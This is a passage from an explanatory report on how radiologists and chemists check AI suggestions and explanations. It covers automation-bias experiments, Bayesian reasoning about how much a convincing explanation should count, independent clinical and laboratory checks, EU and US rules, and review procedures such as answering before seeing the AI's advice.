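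Rule-based programs typically mark the structural alert on the molecule and give a written reason for concern, often with examples of known mutagens. This is close to a combined text and visual explanation. It is also more faithful than most explanations of neural networks, because the marked group triggered the rule that produced the warning.

The reviewer still has to decide whether the alert matters in this particular molecule. If an impurity contains the same alert as the drug, in the same chemical surroundings, and the drug has tested negative for mutagenicity, the guideline allows the company to treat the impurity as non-mutagenic too. The highlight and the text help the reviewer find the relevant comparison, but the evidence about mutagenicity comes from the test on the drug.

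Routine use shows that experts can work with marked atoms and written reasons together, but not that the explanations make their decisions more accurate. Counting how often reviewers overrule the software would not settle this, because they can overrule correct predictions. Researchers would need to compare the reviewers' conclusions with Ames test results and include some reviewers who saw the predictions without the reasons.

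### An experiment that chemists could run

A similar experiment on synthesis would not be especially hard to set up. Sadowski and colleagues planned to release 500 of their labelled reactions. Researchers could generate a written reason and atom highlights for each, and show every chemist some reactions with text, some with highlights, some with both and some with neither. They would separately count the sound reactions that chemists accepted and the flawed ones they rejected.

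Flawed reactions with selectivity problems or competing groups, like the ether synthesis, would be a better test than nonsensical ones. Chemists would probably reject most of the nonsensical reactions whatever the format, just as they rejected the crude suggestions in the blind comparison.

Several chemists should judge each reaction, so that the researchers can report how often the chemists agree. The existing labels are only expert opinions, so a chemist who disagrees with one might be right. The experiment would be much stronger if it also used reactions that someone had already tried in the laboratory, including some that failed.

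## Why must someone still check the result when the explanation looks sound?

An explanation comes from the same system as the advice it supports, so it does not independently confirm that advice. It can look sound when the advice is wrong, as the misleading explanations in the 2024 chest X-ray experiment did. Someone therefore has to check the advice against evidence that the system did not supply, such as an earlier scan or a test reaction. That person can also make mistakes, and overruling a more accurate AI can add errors.

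### How much evidence is a convincing reason?

A convincing explanation supports the advice only if such explanations appear more often with right advice than with wrong advice. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how much difference the explanation should make:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid E)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{right})}{P(E\mid\text{wrong})}$$

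As an invented example, suppose an AI is right in 70% of cases, and its explanations look sound for 90% of its right suggestions and 80% of its wrong ones. The odds that a suggestion is right start at 70 to 30, or 2.33. A sound-looking explanation multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.80, which gives 2.63. The probability rises only from 70% to 72%, so the doctor has learned almost nothing. If the system writes an equally convincing reason for any label, the multiplier is 1 and the probability stays at 70%.

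A CT scan could be much more informative. If it confirmed 90% of the right suggestions and only 10% of the wrong ones, a confirming scan would multiply the odds that a suggestion was right by 9 and raise the probability to 95%.

A doctor who reads "opacity at the right lung base" and then finds the opacity has checked part of the explanation. But the doctor and the AI have looked at the same X-ray, and the same fold of skin could mislead both. Suppose the doctor's own reading puts the odds of pneumonia at 3 to 1, or 75%, and the AI's agreement would triple those odds to 9 to 1, or 90%, if it came from separate evidence. If both are responding to the same shadow in the same way, the odds stay at 3 to 1.

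Agreement can still make people more confident. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some radiology residents changed their confidence but not their assessment after seeing the AI's output. Their main reason was greater trust in the AI, and the researchers think this may reflect passive reassurance.

### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

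*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. In its clearest example, an AI claims that there is a way through a maze, and the person cannot check this without solving the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not allow this, and the team did better than both the person and the AI in only three. In those three, the team also did better than both when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

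This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, presumably knowing the experiments' results. None of the tasks involved reading X-rays or planning syntheses. Fok and Weld's standard is also strict, because an explanation could improve a doctor's decisions without making the doctor and AI together perform better than the AI alone.

Explanations in the same format can differ in whether they let a reader verify the answer. Fok and Weld compare two systems that both highlight text. The first, asked where Albert Einstein was born, highlights a sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace as Ulm, so the reader can verify the answer. The second highlights praise for the special effects in a film review and wrongly labels the review as positive. The praise does appear in the review, but the reader has to read the rest to learn that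 the reviewer thought the film was terrible.

A highlighted break in a rib on an X-ray answers the question, as the sentence about Ulm does. A highlighted opacity is more like the praise for the special effects, because it doesn't show which disease caused it.

In a variation of Fok and Weld's maze, there are three exits and a person must decide which is closest. Drawing only the path to the recommended exit does not help much, because the person still has to find the other two paths. Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit if the AI drew the shortest path to all three exits, though they did not test this. A diagnosis is often a similar comparison, so when an explanation covers only the suggested disease, the doctor still has to do most of the work of comparing it with the alternatives.

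Choosing a reaction site also means comparing the possible sites. In the paracetamol example, an explanation that covered only the nitrogen would be harder to test against what the chemist knows than one that showed both the nitrogen and the oxygen and gave a reason why the nitrogen reacts faster.

A faulty explanation doesn't prove that the result is wrong either. If a lung cancer program highlights something outside the lung on a CT scan, the doctor has good reason to distrust it. But the patient may still have cancer, so the doctor has to read the scan from the beginning, and the AI has saved no time.

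### Independent checks in the clinic and the laboratory

An independent check uses information that the AI did not have or a method that would not fail in the same way. In each field, the quick checks tend to be the less conclusive ones:

| Check | Usual cost and delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's own look at the X-ray | Minutes | Disease that the X-ray doesn't show, or a shadow that misleads both reader and AI |
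| Earlier scans and patient history | Minutes, if available | A new disease that looks like an old one |
| CT scan, laboratory test or biopsy | Hours to days, with some cost or risk to the patient | Disease outside the area tested, or a condition with no definitive test |
| Follow-up | Days to years | Harm that occurs before the answer is known |
| Published reactions | Minutes to hours | A competing group that the known molecules lacked, and failures that nobody published |
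| Small test reaction with analysis of the product | Hours to days, longer if the chemist has to make the starting materials | Problems that appear only on a larger scale |

An earlier X-ray is especially useful when the AI has seen only the current one. If the same opacity was there three years ago, it is more likely to be a scar than a new pneumonia, even if the explanation describes the opacity well.

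Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured the value of this kind of information. Each radiologist read some X-rays with the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, and others without them. This information reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the specialists' reference diagnosis by 4.0%, a small but statistically significant improvement. The AI in the experiment had only the X-ray.

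Agarwal and colleagues point out that no definitive test exists for most diseases seen on a chest X-ray. An enlarged heart, for example, can be confirmed only by imaging, surgery or an autopsy. Doctors also usually order further tests only when they already suspect something. A hospital that counted the AI's mistakes only among patients who had a CT scan would therefore miss most of the patients whom both the AI and the doctor had wrongly cleared.

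Follow-up can find some of those mistakes. In breast screening, researchers count interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. Counting them is a good way to judge a screening programme, but the count comes too late to correct the original reading.

Chemists have a firmer check because they can run the proposed reaction, but they must choose an analysis that can distinguish the possible products. In the paracetamol example, reaction at the oxygen instead of the nitrogen would give a different compound with the same formula, C₈H₉NO₂. Mass spectrometry, which measures molecular mass, would give the same result for both, so a chemist who checked only the mass could wrongly conclude that the product confirmed the AI's explanation. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) distinguishes the two compounds because it responds to the surroundings of each hydrogen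 and carbon atom.

A failed reaction is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the proposal may be wrong, or the solvent may have been wet or the temperature too low. The maze has the same asymmetry, since a drawn path that crosses a wall does not prove there is no other way through.

The timing of the check matters too. A chemist can usually test a single step before committing much material to it. But if the doubtful step is the tenth in a route, the chemist may have to carry out the first nine before testing it on the real molecule. Expert review and a trial on a simpler, similar molecule are most valuable in such cases. A patient who may have pneumonia often needs treatment before any further test could confirm or rule it out.

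### Reviewers often follow wrong suggestions

People who check every output can still miss mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. Each suggestion was a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging that guides what the doctor does next.

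All the suggestions for the first ten mammograms were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Among the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists' accuracy depended heavily on whether the suggestion was right:

| Radiologists | Number | Accuracy with right suggestion | Accuracy with wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
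| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, chose the correct category in only 45.5% of the cases with a wrong suggestion. That figure is rough because it comes from only five radiologists and 12 wrong suggestions.

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the drop doesn't measure how much worse the radiologists did than they would have done alone. The right suggestions may have raised one figure while the wrong ones lowered the other. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. The inexperienced radiologists were particularly likely to follow suggestions that were too high, which could lead to unnecessary tests.

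The system also appears to have offered a visual explanation. Its interface could display the results as a heatmap, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. The heatmap did not prevent the errors, but Dratsch and colleagues did not compare radiologists with and without it, so it may have helped, harmed or made no difference.

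*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does include a comparison with unaided reading. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. Some marks were false alarms, such as one on a harmless widening where a small vessel branches off. Inexperienced readers rated these cases as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. Experience therefore protected readers fully in this small study, but only partly in the mammography experiment.

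An AI can also mislead people by marking nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers found a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. They had no explanation to question at the site of these cancers.

These experiments contained far more AI mistakes than doctors would normally meet, so they show that readers can be misled but not how often harm occurs. Results were much better in a large Swedish trial of breast screening. Sánchez reports that screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each mammogram in the standard way, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, compared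 with 1.76). The trial tested AI support as a whole rather than explanations, and its results apply to one AI system in one national programme.

### When the AI is more accurate than its reviewer

If an AI is usually right, a conscientious reviewer can do more harm than good. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *c* the share of its mistakes that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils by overruling them. Review raises accuracy only if

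$$(1-p)\,c > p\,s$$

Suppose the AI is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer who corrects 60% of its mistakes and changes 4% of its right answers to wrong ones would fix 30 errors and introduce 38. If the AI were right in only 700 cases, the same reviewer would fix 180 errors and introduce 28. Review might still be worthwhile in the first scenario if the 30 corrections prevented much more harm than the 38 new errors caused.

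Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists underused an AI that outperformed most of them. Their working paper first appeared in July 2023, and the latest version is from August 2026. In the study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients, sometimes with the AI's estimated probability of each finding and sometimes without. They received no explanations. The reference diagnosis was the average opinion of five chest specialists.

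The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18.3%, but did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and hurt when the AI was uncertain.

To explain this, the researchers estimated how radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own. Their best-fitting model is approximately

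$$\log(\text{final odds}) = 0.26\,\log(\text{AI evidence}) + 0.88\,\log(\text{own odds})$$

Here, AI evidence means the factor by which the AI's prediction, on its own, should multiply the odds. If that factor was 10, radiologists acted as if it were about 1.8 (10^0.26). They gave much more weight to their own reading.

The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as separate from their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This can mislead them. Suppose 15% of patients have a certain finding, and a radiologist who notices a suspicious shadow puts the probability at 60%. The AI, having analysed the same shadow, puts it at 30%. The AI's lower estimate should probably make the radiologist less suspicious. But 30% is twice the usual rate, so a radiologist who treated it as fresh evidence would become more suspicious. Giving it full weight would raise the radiologist's estimate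 to 78%.

When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, it did better alone than radiologists did with its help, but radiologists did better than the AI when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues therefore calculated that, for most patients, either the AI or an unaided radiologist should decide. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from an experiment on fact-checking. People again gave the AI too little weight, and made less effort when its prediction was confident.

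Radiologists followed the AI too much in one experiment and too little in another. The settings differed, since Dratsch and colleagues first built up trust with ten correct suggestions and then supplied a definite category, whereas Agarwal and colleagues supplied probabilities. But the same person can also make both mistakes, because a reviewer who cannot tell whether advice is right will accept some wrong advice and reject some that is correct. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, discusses both automation bias and the opposite tendency, algorithmic aversion.

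Fok and Weld think reliance on an AI is appropriate when the AI is expected to do better than the person, and they object to judging reliance only by whether the advice turns out to be right. For example, an uncertain person who is right 60% of the time should follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even though its advice will occasionally be wrong.

That is a good argument for letting an AI decide some cases, but someone has to establish first that it does better. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had seen the alerts one patient at a time, which made the overall failure hard to notice.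 Even if nobody rereads every image, a hospital has to check a sample of results against independent evidence.

### What the EU and US rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Most AI-enabled medical devices count as high-risk.

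These duties do not apply yet. The Act came into force in August 2024, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Sánchez, they will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems. Sánchez also warns that a hospital could meet a human oversight requirement by having someone sign off on the AI's recommendation without examining it.

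US law, by contrast, has since 2016 exempted some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself. This condition resembles Fok and Weld's idea of verification, but a busy doctor who can review the basis may not do so.

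The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, however good its explanations are, so a program that reads chest X-rays remains a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, but the guidance is not legally binding and does not tell doctors how to review each case. Agarwal and colleagues note that the AI tools the FDA approves for clinical decisions usually support a doctor instead of acting alone. Exceptions include a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reading the images.

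Neither set of rules is aimed at synthesis-planning software. The EU Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, and its list of high-risk uses doesn't include synthesis planning. Chemists may have to follow other rules for particular products, such as the ICH M7 guideline on mutagenic impurities in medicines. But for an ordinary proposed reaction, the chemist or laboratory decides how much checking it needs.

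## Which ways of organising the review help experts catch errors?

Ud Din and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to saliency explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe. Researchers have therefore tried changing the review procedure as well as the explanation. Some new procedures saved time or improved accuracy, but there is little evidence that any help experts catch the AI's mistakes.

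| Procedure | Tested on | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first, then see the advice | 19 veterinary radiologists | Less agreement with the AI, no clear gain in accuracy |
| See similar past cases instead of advice | 16 orthopaedists | Small gain that could be chance |
| See a map for each of two opposing diagnoses | 16 spine surgeons and radiologists | Gain for experienced doctors on complex cases |
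| Correct a report that the AI has filled in | 6 radiology residents and 2 students | Faster reading and better agreement with experts |
| Check sentences linked to image regions | Benchmarks | No measure of readers' decisions |
| Choose which bond to break | 18 chemists, as part of a larger system | Faster planning, no clear gain in how reasonable the routes were |
| Run each proposed reaction forwards | Benchmarks | No measure of chemists' decisions |

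### Answering before seeing the advice

A doctor who sees the AI's suggestion first may give it too much weight, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A possible remedy is to make doctors record their own answer first. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist read X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's advice from the start. The other eight saw it only after giving provisional answers, which they could then change. The advice was a confidence score for each finding, with a red triangle beside any score of at least 60%. It included no written reason or saliency map.

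When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw the advice from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing it. Nearly all of this difference came from findings that did not need immediate care. For critical findings, the rates were 67% and 65%, perhaps because radiologists search carefully for those whatever the AI suggests.

To check whether the extra agreement was justified, the researchers looked at the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least. The reference answers for these findings should be the most reliable, because each was a majority vote of 10 to 13 radiologists.

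| Advice | Accuracy, advice from the start | Accuracy, own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 96% | 94% |
| Wrong | 62% | 66% |

Answering first seems to have helped when the AI was wrong, but the 4-point gain is smaller than its standard error of roughly 4.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Even if both differences were real, the 4-point gain on wrong advice would outweigh the 2-point loss on correct advice only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was right about 94% of all the findings.

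Overall accuracy was 91% when radiologists saw the advice from the start and 90% when they gave their own answer first. These figures are not very informative, because only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93%.

The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice hardly used it. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers and kept about 95% of those that conflicted with the AI's. They also rated the AI as less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. This is a drawback because a disagreement between two readers is a good reason to look again.

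The extra step did not noticeably slow the radiologists down. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. But individual averages ranged from about one minute to more than six, so a study of 19 people could have missed a moderate difference.

People who answer before seeing the AI's results can still make use of them. AuntMinnie's *ECR*, a news report from a radiology congress, describes two residents who looked for fractures and wrote a preliminary report before seeing the AI's results. With the AI, they found 91.3% of fractures, up from 84.8%, and still correctly called about 97% of clear exams clear. The AI alone would have raised false alarms on about 120 of the roughly 790 clear exams, but the residents' final reports had false alarms on only about 20.

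The residents evidently accepted many good suggestions and rejected most of the bad ones. Suggestions about fractures are relatively easy to check, because a doctor can often see the break once someone has pointed it out. The report describes no comparison with residents who saw the AI's results first, so the benefit may have come from the advice itself rather than from seeing it later.

Answering first does not fully protect doctors from wrong advice either. In the brain tumour experiment by Jin and colleagues, neurosurgeons graded each scan before seeing the AI's grade, but its wrong grades still led them to abandon some correct answers. Results from lay people are also mixed. Of three earlier experiments that Fogliato and colleagues cite, one found less reliance on wrong advice when people answered first, one found a marginal gain in performance, and one found no difference.

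### Similar past cases instead of a verdict

Some researchers deliberately make decisions take more effort, which they call friction. In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) did this by withholding the AI's verdict. Sixteen orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on 18 X-rays. For each X-ray, the doctor first answered "fracture" or "no fracture". The software then showed three similar X-rays from past patients with known diagnoses, two that matched the doctor's answer and one that contradicted it. The doctor compared them with the current X-ray and gave a final answer.

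Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Doctors changed only 16 of their 288 answers, correcting 11 of their 61 initial mistakes and making five new ones. Cabitza and colleagues report a p-value of 0.53, so a difference this large could easily be chance. They tested the answers before and after as if they came from separate groups. Testing only the 16 changes suits the design better and gives a p-value of about 0.21, which is still not significant.

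Ud Din and colleagues nevertheless describe the gain as significant and count the study as one of the two in which explanations improved safety by reducing over-reliance. But the doctors received no AI prediction, so the study could not measure how often they would have accepted a wrong one. Withholding predictions removes that risk, but it also removes the benefit of correct predictions.

The past cases can also mislead. One X-ray showed a fracture that is hard to see without a CT or MRI scan, and the most similar past cases had no fracture. Comparing them might have led a doctor who correctly suspected a fracture to rule it out.

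Doctors' opinions of the past cases were again a poor guide to how much the cases helped them. Six of the ten specialists became more accurate and none of the six residents did, but the residents rated the cases as more useful than the specialists did.

Cabitza and colleagues did not compare the time taken with and without the past cases. They report that residents took four minutes, or 15%, longer than specialists to finish. This implies that specialists needed about 27 minutes, or 1.5 minutes per X-ray, to give both answers and complete the ratings and the comparison. Other kinds of friction include making people ask for the advice or wait for it to load. According to Fogliato and colleagues, these methods have improved decisions and reduced reliance on AI, but they take more time.

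### A case for each diagnosis

The other study that Ud Din and colleagues count as positive for safety is *From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025). In it, 16 spine surgeons and radiologists diagnosed 18 difficult X-rays, again for spinal fractures. After recording an answer, each doctor saw saliency maps for the opposing diagnoses, without a recommendation, and had to decide which map marked the better evidence.

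Grad-CAM discards the evidence against a diagnosis. Adding a map for the opposite diagnosis could restore some of it. If the "fracture" map highlights a dark line and the "no fracture" map highlights the smooth edge of the same bone, the doctor knows which two features to compare.

Experienced doctors became significantly more accurate on the complex cases (p = 0.045), but less experienced doctors benefited less. The researchers suggest that two competing maps may have been too much for the less experienced doctors to take in. Studying two maps presumably also takes longer than studying one.

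The result is promising but fragile, because its p-value of 0.045 is only just below the usual 0.05 threshold and it comes from one group of doctors reviewing one set of cases. The gain is relative to the doctors' unaided answers, so it doesn't show that two opposing maps are better than a single map or a plain recommendation.

In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza describe a follow-up study that makes this comparison using written reasons. Medical students and clinicians diagnose five cases with a single recommendation and an explanation, then five cases with two competing diagnoses, each supported by a persuasive argument. Some participants get both arguments from one system, and others get them from two. The researchers were still collecting data when they published the plan in 2025.

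The paper acknowledges that everyone sees the single recommendations first, so practice or fatigue could change the results for the second five cases. The method also always supplies a persuasive argument for at least one wrong diagnosis, so it will help only if more doctors switch from a wrong diagnosis to the right one than the reverse.

### Correcting a report that the AI has filled in

In many hospitals, the AI's output could reach the doctor as a draft report. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of reporting chest X-rays from intensive care. Six residents and two medical students read the same 35 X-rays in three sessions, at least two weeks apart. In one session they wrote free text. In another they filled in a template, grading eight items, such as fluid around the left lung, from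 absent to severe. In the third, the AI had already filled in the template and they could change any entry. The researchers had warned the readers that the AI could make mistakes.

| Measure | Free text | Empty template | AI-filled template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with expert majority (kappa) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Time per X-ray | 88 seconds | 37 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Time with eyes fixed on the report | 11 seconds | 5 seconds | 4 seconds |
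| Rapid eye movements over the X-ray | 205 | 123 | 97 |

Replacing free text with the AI-filled template saved 63 seconds, 51 of them due to the template itself. The AI's suggestions accounted for nearly all of the improvement in accuracy, and less experienced readers gained the most.

But the AI alone had a kappa of 0.81, so a reader who submitted its template unchanged would have agreed with the experts more closely than the readers did on average after making their corrections. By this measure, the readers' changes made the reports worse on balance. Khoobi and colleagues see the gap as a sign that readers engaged critically with the suggestions, which is probably true.

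The figures do not separate right suggestions from wrong ones, so they can't show how many of the AI's mistakes the readers caught.

None of the eye-tracking measures differed significantly between the empty and the AI-filled template. This is somewhat reassuring, because a reader who trusts a completed template might glance at the X-ray and move on. But with only eight readers, the study could have missed a moderate drop in attention. Eye tracking also can't show whether a reader searched efficiently or too little.

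### Sentences linked to places on the X-ray

A draft report is easier to check if each statement points to the relevant part of the image. *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes* (Lee, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes GazeX, a model trained partly on recordings of where five radiologists looked while reading chest X-rays. GazeX links each finding to a region of the image and produces an inspection path, an order for examining the X-ray based on the radiologists' eye movements. Radiologists are meant to use the regions and the path to verify or edit the model's suggestions before finalising the report.

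The links should make false statements easier to catch. If the report mentions fluid at the base of the left lung, the radiologist can check the linked region directly. The links help less with omitted findings, which have no link to check. Lee and colleagues hope that the inspection path will help with omissions by showing which areas the model covered. However, they trained the model to follow radiologists' eye movements, so its path could look thorough even if the model failed to recognise a disease in an area it covered.

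Lee and colleagues tested GazeX on writing reports, answering questions about X-rays and locating findings. None of these tests measures whether radiologists make better decisions with it. On the MIMIC-CXR collection, its reports scored 0.460 out of 1 for clinical accuracy, and it answered 65.1% of the questions correctly. These scores suggest that radiologists using it would have mistakes to correct.

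In Wagner and Schlippe's survey, the format closest to GazeX's, a report with a box on the image, was popular but did not prevent many wrong diagnoses. The box was not linked to individual sentences, so GazeX's format, which has such links, might do better. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of radiologists the same draft reports, with the links for only one group, and counting how many deliberately included false statements each group corrects.

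### Letting the chemist choose the bond

In retrosynthesis, a chemist can make the main strategic decision, which bond to break, before seeing the program's suggestions. For paracetamol, the chemist might mark the bond between the nitrogen and the acetyl group. The program then has to find a reaction that forms this bond and suggest starting materials for it.

RetroLens includes a version of this for molecules with large rings, but Shi and colleagues compared whole sets of tools, so their study can't isolate the effect of choosing the bonds. Developers can also test a program on recorded reactions by marking the bond that the original chemist formed and checking whether the program returns the recorded starting materials. This test measures how well the program follows the instruction, but not whether giving such instructions helps chemists find better routes.

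Letting the chemist choose the bond does not prevent the errors that worry chemists most. In the ether example from Zhou and colleagues, a chemist could mark the ether bond and still get the flawed step, because the phenol and the bromide are the expected starting materials for that bond.

### Running the reaction forwards

Software can also check a proposed step by passing the starting materials to a second model that predicts their product. If the predicted product is the target, the step passes. Developers often use this check to score retrosynthesis programs, because it gives credit for sensible routes that differ from the recorded one. No experiment seems to have tested whether showing chemists the check's result helps them reject bad steps.

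The check is useful for catching mistakes that only one of the models makes, such as a starting material with a missing carbon. It is much weaker when both models learned from the same reactions. For example, the Molecular Transformer learned its bias towards para products from patent data. A retrosynthesis model trained on the same patents could propose a para reaction that would not happen, and the Molecular Transformer would confirm it.

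Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program proposes 100 steps, 80 of them sound, and that the forward model passes 76 of the sound ones. If the forward model makes different mistakes from the first program, it might pass only 4 of the 20 flawed steps, so 76 of the 80 steps that pass (95%) would be sound. If it shares most of the first program's mistakes and passes 16 of the flawed steps, 76 of the 92 steps that pass (83%) would be sound, barely above the 80% in the original proposals.

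A forward model trained only on successful reactions also tends to predict a product even when the starting materials would not react. Training it on failed experiments, or adding a separate set of chemical rules as SureRoute does, would make the second check more independent.

Chemists would probably learn more from seeing the forward model's competing predictions than from being told only that a step passed. In the epoxidation studied by Kovács and colleagues, the model rated the right product only slightly more likely than the wrong one. A program that reported only the top prediction would pass this step, but showing both products would give the chemist a specific selectivity problem to consider.
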